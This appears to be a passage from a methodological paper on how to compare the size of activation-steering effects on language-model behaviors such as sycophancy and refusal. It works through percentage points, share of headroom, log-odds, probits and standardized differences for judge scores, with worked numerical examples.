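Hake preferred the normalized gain partly because, in his data, it did not correlate with the score before the course. Nissen and colleagues tested this with data from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses. They compared the normalized gain with Cohen's d, which divides the change in the average score by the standard deviation of the scores. Across courses, the correlation with the starting average was 0.43 for the normalized gain and −0.11 for Cohen's d. The correlation for Cohen's d was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

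The choice of measure affected how often men appeared to improve more than women in a study by Nissen and colleagues. They calculated the normalized gain and Cohen's d separately for men and women in 43 courses. Men started with higher scores in 41 of them. Men improved more in 33 courses by the normalized gain, but in 22, about half, by Cohen's d. Nissen and colleagues concluded that the normalized gain favors groups that start with higher scores, and recommended Cohen's d.

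In their results, the raw gain in points correlated with the starting average at only 0.11, which helps explain why. Classes that started high gained about as many points as classes that started low, but they had less headroom, so dividing by headroom made their gains look larger. In these data, the adjustment created most of the dependence on starting average it was supposed to remove.

It is less clear whether that is a bias. If better-prepared classes do learn more, a sound measure should correlate with the starting score, and Nissen and colleagues themselves point out that earlier achievement predicts later achievement. Coletta and Steinert (2020), in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*, objected that the analysis omitted relevant control variables. Navarrete and colleagues defend the normalized gain on theoretical grounds, arguing that if students learn a fixed fraction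 of what they don't yet know, it recovers that fraction exactly. Donnelly, Mailloux-Huberdeau and colleagues, in *Comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for Force Concept Inventory results*, report that studies conflict on how the two measures relate to the starting score, so evidence from other classes does not settle the question.

Steering researchers can run a similar check by steering one behavior from several base rates. Nguyen and colleagues reduced sycophancy from 96.1% to 25.1% in one case and from 33.7% to 24.3% in another. With a target of zero, those drops cover 74% and 28% of the headroom, so the shares still differ greatly. If random guessing puts the practical floor at 25%, the shares become much closer, at 100% and 108%. The share above 100% shows that 25% is only an approximate floor. A share of headroom can depend as much on the choice of $L$ as on the measured rates,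 so researchers should report which limit they used and why.

### The measure that fits depends on how steering works

Colnet and colleagues ask how a treatment would have to act for a given measure to stay the same across groups with different base rates. In one of their examples, a drug for high blood pressure cuts the five-year risk of stroke from 20% to 12% in one group of patients and from 1.5% to 0.9% in another. The risk ratio is 0.6 in both groups, but the risk difference is 8 percentage points in the first and 0.6 percentage points in the second. Doctors have to treat 13 patients to prevent one stroke in the first group and 167 in the second.

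The risk difference is constant across groups if the treatment changes every group's risk by the same number of percentage points, the risk ratio if it multiplies every group's risk by the same factor, and the odds ratio if it shifts every group's log-odds by the same amount. Colnet and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of measures, only the risk difference can separate the treatment's effect from the baseline both in each subgroup and in the whole population.

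The proof supports using percentage points only if the effect in points can be set independently of the baseline. With rates, that is possible only where the baseline leaves enough room. A base rate of 5%, for example, cannot fall by 20 points.

Colnet and colleagues use Russian roulette to show how the risk difference can mislead. Each player has a one-in-six chance of dying from the game, but some would have died of other causes during the study anyway. If $b$ is the risk of death without the game, the risk with it is

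$$b+\tfrac{1}{6}(1-b)$$

The risk difference, $(1-b)/6$, shrinks toward zero in groups already likely to die, although the game is equally deadly for everyone. The survival ratio is 5/6 in every group. The share of headroom is the fraction of would-be survivors whom the game kills, which is one sixth in every group. Navarrete and colleagues' model of learning has the same form, with unlearned material in place of survivors.

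For a treatment that never harms anyone, the corresponding fraction is one minus the risk ratio. In the constructed example, if steering never turned a good reply into a bad one, it corrected 40% of the replies that would have been sycophantic and 70% of those that would have been harmful. The biostatistician Mindel Sheps recommended this kind of comparison in 1958, arguing that the denominator should be the number of people "who could have been affected".

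Even then, the overall share can vary with the mix of prompts. Suppose that steering corrects 80% of harmful replies to mild requests and 20% of those to severe ones, and that two models each give ten harmful replies without steering. If the first model gives eight of them to mild requests and two to severe ones, steering corrects 68% on average. If the second gives two and eight, the figure is 32%. The vector works equally well on both models within each type of request, so comparing shares within each type would avoid the false conclusion that it suits the first model better.

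The assumption that steering only helps is more doubtful. Some prompts are anti-steerable, meaning that steering moves the model in the opposite direction to the one intended. A fall from 100 sycophantic replies to 60 could mean that steering corrected 40 and made no others sycophantic, or that it corrected 60 and made 20 good replies sycophantic. The share is 40% in both cases, but in the second it understates the fraction of sycophantic replies that steering corrected, which is 60%.

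In a medical trial, researchers usually cannot tell these cases apart, because each patient either receives the treatment or does not. Steering researchers can run the same prompt with and without steering. If the model always chooses its most likely next token, they can count how many replies steering corrected and how many it spoiled. If it samples its replies at random, they need several replies per prompt in each condition, since some answers would change even without steering. When the number of spoiled replies is close to zero, the share of headroom has the literal meaning that Sheps intended. Otherwise the two counts are more informative than the share, because a vector that corrects 60 replies and spoils 20 has a different problem from one that corrects 40 and spoils none.

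## Measuring change in log-odds

Measuring how far a vector shifted a model's underlying tendency requires a scale on which the same shift is possible from any starting rate. Percentage points don't allow this, because a rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. The usual alternative is log-odds, the scale used in logistic regression, which has no upper or lower limit. Whether equal changes in log-odds mean equal shifts in tendency depends on how steering works and how much the test prompts differ.

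### From rates to log-odds

The odds of a behavior are the probability that the model shows it divided by the probability that it does not, or $p/(1-p)$. A rate of 50% gives odds of 1, and a rate of 5% gives odds of 0.053 (1 to 19). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a rate of 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and their magnitude grows without limit as the rate approaches 0% or 100%.

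The odds ratio is the steered odds divided by the unsteered odds. Its logarithm, the log odds ratio, is the change in log-odds:

$$\ln \text{OR}=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

In the constructed example, the odds of sycophantic agreement fell from 1 to 0.43, which gives a log odds ratio of −0.85. The odds of harmful compliance fell from 0.053 to 0.015, an odds ratio of 0.29 and a log odds ratio of −1.24. By this measure, steering had the larger effect on harmful compliance.

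The risk ratio gave the same ranking, but that is weak confirmation because the odds of a rare behavior are almost the same as its rate. The odds ratio for harmful compliance (0.29) therefore nearly equals the risk ratio (0.30). One advantage of the odds ratio over the risk ratio is that it turns into its inverse when good outcomes are counted instead of bad ones, as Colnet and colleagues point out. The log odds ratios in the example would become +0.85 and +1.24, and the ranking would stay the same.

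Small counts are a serious problem for this measure. If steering had left two harmful replies instead of three, the log odds ratio would be −1.65, and with four it would be −0.95. With none it would be infinite. A common fix is to add half a reply to every count, which would change the infinite value to −3.10. Adding a tenth of a reply would give −4.67, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

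### The same rates on a normal curve

Using log-odds amounts to assuming that an S-shaped logistic curve turns the model's tendency into a rate. The cumulative normal curve has almost the same shape and is equally reasonable. It gives the probit scale, on which a rate of 30% becomes −0.524, because 30% of a normal distribution lies more than 0.524 standard deviations below its mean.

| Rate | Log-odds | Probit |
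|---|---|---|
| 50% (sycophantic agreement, unsteered) | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 30% (sycophantic agreement, steered) | −0.85 | −0.524 |
| 5% (harmful compliance, unsteered) | −2.94 | −1.645 |
| 1.5% (harmful compliance, steered) | −4.18 | −2.170 |

On the probit scale, the two shifts are −0.524 and −0.525, so steering worked equally well on both behaviors. In log-odds, the shift in harmful compliance was almost 50% larger than the shift in sycophantic agreement. In percentage points, sycophantic agreement fell much more. The scales can rank the two effects differently because the example fails the interval test.

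Log-odds and probits differ most near 0% and 100%, where the normal curve flattens out faster. On the log-odds scale, halving a small rate takes a shift of about 0.7, whether the rate falls from 1% to 0.5% or from 0.1% to 0.05%. On the probit scale, those shifts are 0.25 and 0.20, and they keep shrinking as the rate falls. One probit unit equals about 1.6 log-odds units at a rate of 50%, 1.75 at 20% or 80%, 2.2 at 5%, and 2.6 at 1.5%. The choice of curve therefore makes little difference if all four rates in a comparison lie between 20% and 80%, but it can determine the ranking if one behavior starts at 50% and the other at 5%.

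We can seldom tell from data whether the logistic or the normal curve is right. If we stretch the normal curve to match the logistic one as closely as possible, the two never differ by more than one percentage point, which is about the standard error of a 1.5% rate measured on 200 prompts. When a rate is near 0% or 100%, it is sensible to report results on both scales and to claim a ranking only if both give the same one.

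*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compares the steering strength a model needs in ordinary chat with the strength it needs when working as an agent with tools, fitting five different curves to the same results. In all five comparisons, the direction of the difference was the same under every curve. Its estimated size varied by a factor of up to 2.99, so Pinto claims only the direction.

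### Why steering might add a constant to the log-odds

There would be a good reason to prefer log-odds if steering added the same amount to them whatever the starting rate. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive exactly this from an assumption about how models represent concepts. They assume that the activations $h$ are a sum of concept directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. They also assume that logistic regression can recover the probability $p$ of a concept from the activations, using weights that point along the concept's own direction $d$:

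$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=d\cdot h+b$$

The dot product $d\cdot h$ measures how much of the concept is present in the activations, and $b$ is a constant. Steering replaces $h$ with $h+\lambda d$, so the log-odds become

$$d\cdot(h+\lambda d)+b=(d\cdot h+b)+\lambda\lVert d\rVert^2$$

The part in parentheses is the unsteered log-odds. Steering adds $\lambda\lVert d\rVert^2$, which is the same for every prompt because it does not contain $h$. The log-odds rise linearly with the coefficient $\lambda$, and the probability follows an S-curve.

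Bigelow and colleagues combine this with the effect of examples in the prompt. If the prompt contains $N$ earlier answers that show the behavior, their full equation is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a\lambda+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the examples and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. Real steering vectors only approximate the true direction, so they estimate $a$ from data. If the equation holds, it separates the two things that a comparison between behaviors has to keep apart, since $b$ captures the base rate and $a$ the effect of steering.

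They tested the equation on five sets of 1,000 questions about psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of nihilism. Each question asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say a certain statement. They recorded the probability of the answer that fitted the persona at 29 steering strengths, with 0 to 128 examples in the prompt. For strengths left out of the fit, the predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average. The correlations were 0.97 to 0.98 in a larger Llama model and in models from two other families. Steering had no clear effect in another small model, Phi-4-mini.

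This is good evidence that log-odds are a useful scale for such questions, but weaker than the correlation suggests. Bigelow and colleagues deliberately chose personas that models rarely adopt on their own and that the researchers expected to respond strongly. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits with a higher base rate, such as an interest in science. Much of the variation also came from the examples in the prompt, which can raise the probability almost to 100% without any steering. A normal curve would probably have fitted nearly as well, so the test can't show whether a drop from 5% to 1.5% is a larger shift than a drop from 50% to 30%.

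The straight line also held only up to a strength of about 3 for the three dark personality traits and about 1.5 for the two kinds of nihilism. Beyond those limits, the probability drifted toward 50%. A comparison between narcissism and nihilism at a strength of 2.5 would have narcissism inside its range and nihilism outside it.

### Where the straight line bends

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains some of this bending. It analyzes a simplified language model in which a concept is a set of tokens. Steering with strength $\lambda$ multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $e^{\lambda M(z)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in contexts that show the concept, minus its average in contexts that do not. Steering therefore shifts probability from other tokens to those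 typical of the concept.

For any two tokens, the rescaling cancels out, and steering changes the log-odds of one against the other by exactly $\lambda[M(z)-M(z')]$. A yes-or-no question involves only two tokens, so a straight line should work best there.

When the model can express a concept with many tokens, the shift in log-odds can depend on the prompt and may not grow in proportion to strength, even in this idealized model. Suppose the concept has two tokens with $M$ values of 1 and 3, and every other token has a value of 0. On a prompt where the first token starts with 90% of the concept's probability, raising the strength from 0 to 1 adds 1.49 to the concept's log-odds. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds another 2.36, because the second token comes to hold most of the concept's probability. On a prompt where the two tokens start out equal, the first step adds 2.43.

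Real models also normalize their activations, rescaling them to a standard size, before computing the logits. At very high strengths, the added vector is much larger than the original activations, so it makes up almost all of the rescaled result. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as strength increases, the logits approach values that depend on the steering vector and not on the prompt. This may be why the persona probabilities drifted toward 50%. "Yes" was the matching answer to half of the questions, so a model that gives the same answer to every question matches the persona half the time.

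If steering is strong enough to bring all prompts to the same end point, the log odds ratio depends on the base rate again. Nguyen and colleagues' sycophancy results appear to fit this pattern. The drops from starting rates of 96.1% and 33.7% correspond to log odds ratios of −4.30 and −0.46. The first is about nine times the second, a larger ratio than between the drops in percentage points. The two starting rates come from different models, so the shifts need not have been equal, but converting to log-odds did not remove the dependence on the starting rate.

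The evidence from free text is weaker. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had a judge model decide whether the concept was present. The share of replies with the concept mostly followed an S-curve, except where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. An S-curve is a much less specific result than a straight line in log-odds, because many different curves are S-shaped.

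The direction of a steering effect on answer options sometimes does not carry over to free text. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested published vectors in two models. The refusal vector greatly increased the choice of refusing answers on two-option questions but did not increase refusal in free text. The sycophancy vector had no positive effect on the questions but made free text more sycophantic. Hallucination increased in both formats. Raj, however, found that steering hallucination up and steering it down both raised the judge's grade, from 1.86 to about 2.08. To support a claim about free text, researchers therefore need rates from free text rather than a log odds ratio from persona questions.

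### The slope of the logit difference

On a two-option question, researchers can compute the log-odds of an answer directly from the model's logits. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the two answers, the probability of the first, considering only these two, is $e^{z^+}/(e^{z^+}+e^{z^-})$, so its log-odds are $z^+-z^-$. The change in this difference under steering is a log odds ratio.

Tan and colleagues average the logit difference over the test prompts at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line by least squares. They call the slope of this line steerability. It plays the same role as $a$ in Bigelow and colleagues' equation. A slope of 2 means that adding the vector once raises the log-odds by 2 on average, which multiplies the odds on a typical prompt by about 7.4. Because the seven coefficients are symmetric around zero, the slope has a simple form:

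$$s=\frac{1}{7}\sum_k \lambda_k\,\bar m(\lambda_k)$$

Here $\bar m(\lambda_k)$ is the average logit difference at coefficient $\lambda_k$, and 7 is the sum of the squared coefficients. The unsteered score has a weight of zero, so the base rate does not enter the formula. The scores at ±1.5 have three times the weight of those at ±0.5, even though the relationship is most likely to stop being linear at high strengths. The slope also doesn't show whether a vector works better in one direction than the other. A vector that adds 2 to the logit difference per unit of upward steering and has no effect downward has a slope of 1, the same as a vector that shifts it by 1 per unit in both directions.

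The measure is still in use. Braun uses it to compare how well different behaviors can be steered and ranks datasets accordingly, and Bhattarai and Alhanai calculate it for 38 datasets in six models. Both follow Tan and colleagues' definition, in which the coefficient multiplies the vector without first normalizing its length. This is the main obstacle to comparing slopes across behaviors, because doubling a vector's length doubles its slope if the response is linear.

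*Genesis Steering* (2026) compares refusal vectors whose lengths in one model range from 2.8 to 5.9. When all the vectors had the same length, they needed similar strengths to change the model's response to the median prompt. With the original lengths, the coefficients needed for harmful requests would have ranged from 0.82 to 2.46, mostly because the lengths differed. The longer vectors would have seemed more efficient even though their directions were no better.

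Vector length seems to affect published slopes too. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's persona datasets, the slope correlated with the vector's squared length at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, but at only −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models. The rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values, were between 0.44 and 0.74 in all six models. A behavior's rank by raw slope therefore probably depends partly on the length of its vector.

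Raj deals with this by rescaling every behavior's vector to the average length at its layer, so that a coefficient of 1 is an equally large push for each behavior. But length may carry information, because a long vector means that the examples with and without the behavior lie far apart in the model's activations. The raw slope measures the effect of adding that whole difference, while the rescaled slope measures the effect of a step of fixed length. A paper that ranks behaviors should specify which slope it uses.

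Equal vector lengths do not make slopes comparable if the response to steering is curved for one of the behaviors. Pinto found that changing the steering strength could change which of two settings showed the larger effect, and a single slope cannot capture that. Even a steep slope may not produce a visible change in behavior. If steering raises the logit difference from −10 to −6, the odds of the answer increase more than fiftyfold, but its probability is still only 0.25%.

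### Pooling prompts can hide part of the shift

Even if steering adds the same amount to the log-odds of every prompt, the log odds ratio calculated from the overall rates can be much smaller than that amount. Suppose half of the prompts for one behavior start at 10% and half at 90%, while the prompts for a second behavior all start at 50%. Steering adds 2.0 to the log-odds of every prompt.

| Prompts | Unsteered | Steered | Log odds ratio |
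|---|---|---|---|
| First behavior, prompts starting at 10% | 10% | 45.1% | 2.00 |
| First behavior, prompts starting at 90% | 90% | 98.5% | 2.00 |
| First behavior, all prompts | 50% | 71.8% | 0.93 |
| Second behavior, all prompts | 50% | 88.1% | 2.00 |

The two behaviors have the same base rate and the same shift on every prompt, yet the second appears to respond more than twice as strongly. This happens because the overall figure averages the rates before converting them to log-odds, and the prompts that started at 90% had room to add only 8.5 percentage points to that average.

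Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values for the subgroups. The risk difference is collapsible. In the first behavior, the two halves gained 35.1 and 8.5 points, which average to the overall gain of 21.8. In a medical example from Colnet and colleagues, the odds ratio is not collapsible, since it is 0.167 among women and 0.166 among men but 0.26 in the two groups together, even though both groups receive the treatment in equal proportions and the comparison is unbiased. When the shift in log-odds is the same on every prompt, pooling prompts with different starting rates always brings the log odds ratio closer to zero.

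This could reverse the ranking in the constructed example. Suppose half of the sycophancy prompts started at 10% and half at 90%. To lower the overall rate from 50% to 30%, steering would have to shift every prompt by −1.86, not −0.85. If the harmful requests all started at 5%, their shift would still be −1.24, so sycophancy would have moved further. The overall rates are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine which behavior had the larger shift per prompt.

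Social scientists face a closely related problem when they compare logistic regression coefficients across groups. In *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (1999), the sociologist Paul Allison examined the promotion of male and female biochemists. Publishing another article seemed to raise the log-odds of promotion about twice as much for men as for women. But logistic regression fixes the amount of unexplained variation at the same value in every group. If unmeasured factors varied more among the women, the women's coefficients would have been too small even if articles mattered equally for both.

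Carina Mood's *Logistic Regression: Why We Cannot Do What We Think We Can Do, and What We Can Do About It* (2010) extends the warning to comparisons between samples, time periods and models with different variables. One alternative Mood discusses is reporting average effects on the probability, which this problem barely affects. In steering research, that means going back to percentage points and their dependence on headroom. Researchers who want to compare shifts in tendency have to deal with the differences between prompts directly.

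For two-option questions, the solution is easy. The average logit difference converts to log-odds before averaging, so it would give 2.0 for both behaviors in the table. For free text, researchers can sample several replies to each prompt with and without steering and fit a mixed logistic model, which allows every prompt its own starting point:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=u_i+(\beta+b_i)\,x$$

Here $p_i$ is the rate on prompt $i$, and $x$ is 1 with steering and 0 without. The prompt's unsteered log-odds are $u_i$, the average shift is $\beta$, and $b_i$ is how far this prompt's shift departs from the average. The $b_i$ term matters because shifts vary between prompts, and Tan and colleagues found that some prompts are even anti-steerable. $\beta$ is the quantity to compare between behaviors. The model should estimate the spread of the $u_i$ separately for each behavior, because assuming a common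 spread would bring back the problem that Allison described. Most software also assumes that the $u_i$ are normally distributed, which would be a poor description of prompts whose unsteered rates cluster at 10% and 90%.

A simpler check needs only one randomly sampled reply per prompt in each condition. The researcher counts the prompts on which the behavior appears only with steering and those on which it appears only without. For a single prompt, the ratio of the probabilities of these two outcomes is

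$$\frac{(1-p_0)\,p_1}{p_0\,(1-p_1)}$$

which is the odds ratio for that prompt. If every prompt has the same odds ratio, the ratio of the two counts estimates it regardless of where the prompts started. With 1,000 prompts for the first behavior in the table, the expected counts are about 252 and 34, and the logarithm of 252/34 is 2.00. When the shift varies between prompts, this figure is no longer a simple average, and the mixed model is the better choice.

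Both methods require randomly sampled replies to estimate the shift on each prompt in free text. If the model always chooses its most likely next token, each prompt produces the same reply every time, so the prompt's rate is either 0% or 100% and its log-odds are infinite. The overall log odds ratio can still be calculated, but it then measures the shift relative to the spread of the prompts' thresholds.

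## Putting graded judge scores on a common scale

Grades from a judge model preserve distinctions that a yes-or-no score loses, but they have no natural unit and usually provide no rate to convert to log-odds. Comparing ten points of sycophancy with ten points of refusal therefore requires an assumption about how points on the two scales correspond.

### Why ten points on two rubrics can differ

How much change in behavior one point represents depends on the rubric. Suppose steering turns partial refusals into full refusals on 20% of the prompts and changes nothing else. If a partial refusal scores 50 and a full one scores 100, the average rises by 10 points. If a partial refusal scores 80 instead, the same replies raise the average by only 4.

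Ong and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each of their 67 behaviors, usually with four levels and a worked example for each level. They describe the scores as "not scale-calibrated" and treat them as ordinal, so a higher score means more of the behavior, but the gaps between levels need not be equal. When they steered one behavior and scored the others, the scored behavior explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of the change, depending on the model, while the steered behavior explained only 5% to 15%. Some behaviors may be easier to disturb than others, but the same pattern would appear if some rubrics counted a small difference as a whole level. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

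Partly for this reason, Ong and colleagues evaluate their forecasts of side effects with rank correlations. But ranking behaviors by how much a vector changed their scores still assumes that a point represents about the same amount of change on every rubric.

### Dividing by a standard deviation

The usual remedy is the standardized mean difference, which Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, list beside the plain difference in means as a measure for graded outcomes in medical trials:

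$$d=\frac{\bar y_1-\bar y_0}{s}$$

Here $\bar y_0$ and $\bar y_1$ are the average unsteered and steered scores, and $s$ is a standard deviation. Multiplying every score by ten leaves $d$ unchanged, because the multiplication affects the numerator and the denominator equally. The unit is no longer a point on the rubric but a typical amount of variation in the scores. Researchers can choose among at least three standard deviations:

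- The unsteered standard deviation, $s_0$, describes how much the scores vary between prompts before steering.
- The pooled standard deviation combines the unsteered and steered spreads. With equal numbers of prompts, it is $\sqrt{(s_0^2+s_1^2)/2}$.
- The standard deviation of the per-prompt changes is $\sqrt{s_0^2+s_1^2-2rs_0s_1}$, where $r$ is the correlation between the unsteered and steered scores on the same prompts. Psychologists write the resulting effect as $d_z$.

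A small invented dataset shows how much this choice matters. A researcher steers a model toward sycophancy on six prompts and toward refusal on six others, and a judge grades every reply from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Scores on the six prompts | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, unsteered | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 45 | 18.7 |
| Sycophancy, steered | 30, 50, 55, 60, 80, 85 | 60 | 20.2 |
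| Refusal, unsteered | 90, 92, 94, 94, 96, 98 | 94 | 2.8 |
| Refusal, steered | 98, 99, 97, 98, 98, 98 | 98 | 0.6 |

| Measure | Sycophancy | Refusal | Larger effect on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in points | 15 | 4 | Sycophancy |
| Divided by the unsteered standard deviation | 0.80 | 1.41 | Refusal |
| Divided by the pooled standard deviation | 0.77 | 1.95 | Refusal |
| Divided by the standard deviation of the changes | 3.35 | 1.32 | Sycophancy |

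Refusal has the largest effect in the two middle rows because its scores are bunched near the top of the scale. Its unsteered standard deviation is only 2.8 points, so a 4-point change in refusal is a larger standardized effect than a 15-point change in sycophancy. Pooling the steered and unsteered standard deviations inflates the effect further, because steering moves nearly every refusal score to about 98 and leaves almost no spread. If a judge gave 99 to every unsteered reply and 100 to every steered one, the one-point difference would produce an infinite effect.

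Whether the larger figure is misleading depends on why the scores are so close together. If the replies differ but the rubric's ceiling has compressed their scores, it has probably compressed the measured change too, and dividing by a small standard deviation partly corrects for this. If the replies are alike, dividing makes a trivial change look large. We can't tell which is the case from six scores between 90 and 98.

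Sycophancy regains the lead in the last row because steering raised it by a similar amount on every prompt. Refusal rose by 8 points on the prompt that started at 90 and not at all on the one that started at 98. In other words, $d_z$ reflects how consistent the change was as well as how large. When the two conditions have equal spreads, it is related to the ordinary $d$ by

$$d_z=\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

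so it is larger when $r$ exceeds 0.5 and smaller when $r$ is below 0.5. In the example, $r$ is 0.98 for sycophancy and −0.22 for refusal.

Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, describes the objection to $d_z$ that a high correlation makes a change easier to detect but no bigger. Lakens considers $d_z$ defensible in some situations but generally recommends measures that use the spread of the scores themselves. *Crossing effects in the tactile temporal order judgment task* (2026) uses $d_z$ to combine experiments that measured accuracy in different ways, and treats percentages as continuous scores only when they are not too close to the limits. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?* (2026) reports both $d_z$ and a version that divides by the average of the two conditions' standard deviations, because the two are not interchangeable.

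The unsteered standard deviation is probably the safest of the three for comparing behaviors. Steering cannot change it, so effects at different steering strengths are divided by the same number. But it depends on which prompts the researcher chose. Dropping the sycophancy prompts that started at 20 and 70 raises the average change only from 15 to 16.25 points, but raises the effect in unsteered standard deviations from 0.80 to 1.26. A researcher can therefore get a larger effect in these units just by using prompts with more similar unsteered scores.

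Small samples also make $d$ slightly too large on average. Hedges' correction, as *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* gives it for two independent groups of sizes $n_0$ and $n_1$, is

$$g=d\left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_0+n_1)-9}\right)$$

With 200 replies in each condition, the correction is about 0.2%. With six replies, it is about 8%, which would lower the pooled effects in the example from 0.77 to 0.71 and from 1.95 to 1.80. The correction cannot reverse a ranking when both behaviors have the same number of replies, because it multiplies both effects by the same factor. It is only approximate for paired scores like these.

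Reversals like the one in the invented data also occur in published results. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, used prompts rather than vectors to make models more or less conscientious, then gave them standard tests. Models scored higher with the high-conscientiousness prompts than with the low ones, by 2.6 percentage points on questions about hazardous biology and 4.8 points on questions about moral duties. The standardized differences ($d$) were 1.22 for biology and 0.44 for duties, which reverses the order. Dividing each gap by its $d$ gives standard deviations of about 2 points for biology and 11 for duties. These describe variation across rewordings of the prompt and repeated runs, not across test questions, so they are another possible denominator.

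### Dividing by the range, or using only the order

In a separate analysis, Fitz and colleagues had average scores from personality questionnaires but no standard deviations. They divided each change by the width of the scale, which is 4 for answers from 1 to 5:

$$\text{share of range}=\frac{\bar y_1-\bar y_0}{R}$$

Dividing a change in score by the range of its scale puts 1–5 and 0–100 scores in the same unit, and the result is not inflated when scores are crowded together. This method assumes that the full range of each rubric represents the same amount of change, which depends on how extreme the lowest and highest levels are. When two behaviors already share a 0–100 scale, dividing by the range does not change their ranking. In the invented data, the change is 0.15 of the range for sycophancy and 0.04 for refusal.

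Like Miehling and colleagues' index, the share of the range doesn't account for how much room a score has to rise. Prompting GPT-4.1 to be highly agreeable closed 91% of the available headroom in its agreeableness score, and prompting it to be highly neurotic closed 95% in its neuroticism score. As shares of the range, these increases were 0.20 and 0.60, which makes neuroticism look three times as easy to raise. This is because agreeableness started at 4.13 out of 5 and neuroticism at 2.47.

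Fitz and colleagues suggest treating shares of about 0.25, 0.50 and 0.80 as small, medium and large, in line with conventional labels. Those labels fit poorly here because a score that starts in the middle of its scale can move by at most 0.50 in either direction, so no intervention could have a "large" effect on it.

Another option avoids distances between scores altogether. Take one steered reply and one unsteered reply at random, and ask how often the steered one scores higher, counting a tie as half:

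$$A=P(Y_1>Y_0)+\tfrac12P(Y_1=Y_0)$$

A probability of 0.5 means that neither condition tends to score higher. This probability depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the sycophancy rubric in one way and the refusal rubric in another doesn't change it. That is useful when the behaviors have no common scale. It requires only that the judge order the replies for each behavior correctly.

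In the invented data, $A$ is 0.71 for sycophancy and 0.92 for refusal. The order-based measure therefore also ranks refusal, the behavior near its ceiling, higher, because its unsteered scores are close together and a small increase is enough to exceed them. If both conditions are normally distributed with the same spread, $A$ is a function of $d$, and a $d$ of 0.80 corresponds to an $A$ of 0.71. Comparing each steered reply only with the unsteered reply to the same prompt reverses the ranking again. Sycophancy gets 1.00 because it rose on all six prompts, and refusal gets 0.92 because it rose on five and tied on one.

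Two further limitations matter in practice. Once every steered reply outscores every unsteered one, $A$ is 1 and cannot register any further change. And if the judge uses very few levels, ties pull the measure toward 0.5. With only two levels it reduces to

$$A=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_1-p_0)$$

which is the risk difference in another form. In the earlier yes-or-no example, $A$ is 0.40 for sycophantic agreement (a drop from 50% to 30%) and 0.48 for harmful compliance (from 5% to 1.5%), so harmful compliance again appears to have hardly moved. Using only the order therefore does not remove the effect of the base rate when the scores are coarse.

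### Converting between rates and grades

Researchers sometimes have a rate for one behavior and average grades for another. To compare the two, they need a model of how grades could produce a rate. Suppose each reply shows the behavior to some degree, and a classifier marks the behavior as present whenever that degree exceeds a threshold $C$. The degree is $\mu_0+\sigma\varepsilon$ without steering and $\mu_1+\sigma\varepsilon$ with it, where $\varepsilon$ varies from reply to reply with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

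If $\varepsilon$ follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal, the probability of a yes in condition $k$ is

$$p_k=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\frac{\pi}{\sqrt3}\cdot\frac{\mu_k-C}{\sigma}\right]}$$

The factor $\pi/\sqrt3$, about 1.81, appears because it is the standard deviation of the standard logistic distribution. Taking log-odds removes the exponential:

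$$\ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}=\frac{\pi}{\sqrt3}\cdot\frac{\mu_k-C}{\sigma}$$

Subtracting the unsteered log-odds from the steered log-odds cancels the threshold:

$$\ln\text{OR}=\frac{\pi}{\sqrt3}\cdot\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}=\frac{\pi}{\sqrt3}\,d \qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{\sqrt3}{\pi}\ln\text{OR}\approx0.55\ln\text{OR}$$

Chinn (2000), in a paper on combining odds ratios with mean differences, converts a log odds ratio to a standardized difference by dividing it by 1.81. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis*, prove this rule formally and extend it to the variation between studies. In the yes-or-no example, the log odds ratios of −0.85 for sycophantic agreement and −1.24 for harmful compliance become standardized differences of −0.47 and −0.68.

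If the degree were normally distributed, the probit shifts would already be standardized differences, and both would be −0.52. The conversion is therefore least reliable where the normal and logistic curves diverge. Yang and colleagues find that using the normal distribution instead of the logistic changes the log-odds by at most 0.15 for rates between 5% and 95%. The discrepancy is about 0.25 at 1.5%, the steered rate for harmful compliance.

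The conversion fails more seriously when steering changes the spread of the scores. Suppose steering halves the standard deviation of a behavior's scores but leaves their mean unchanged, so the true $d$ is zero. With a threshold one unsteered standard deviation above the mean, the rate falls from 14% to 2.6%, a log odds ratio of −1.81. With a threshold the same distance below the mean, the log odds ratio is +1.81. The conversion should not be used when the spread changes as much as it does in the invented refusal scores, from 2.8 to 0.6.

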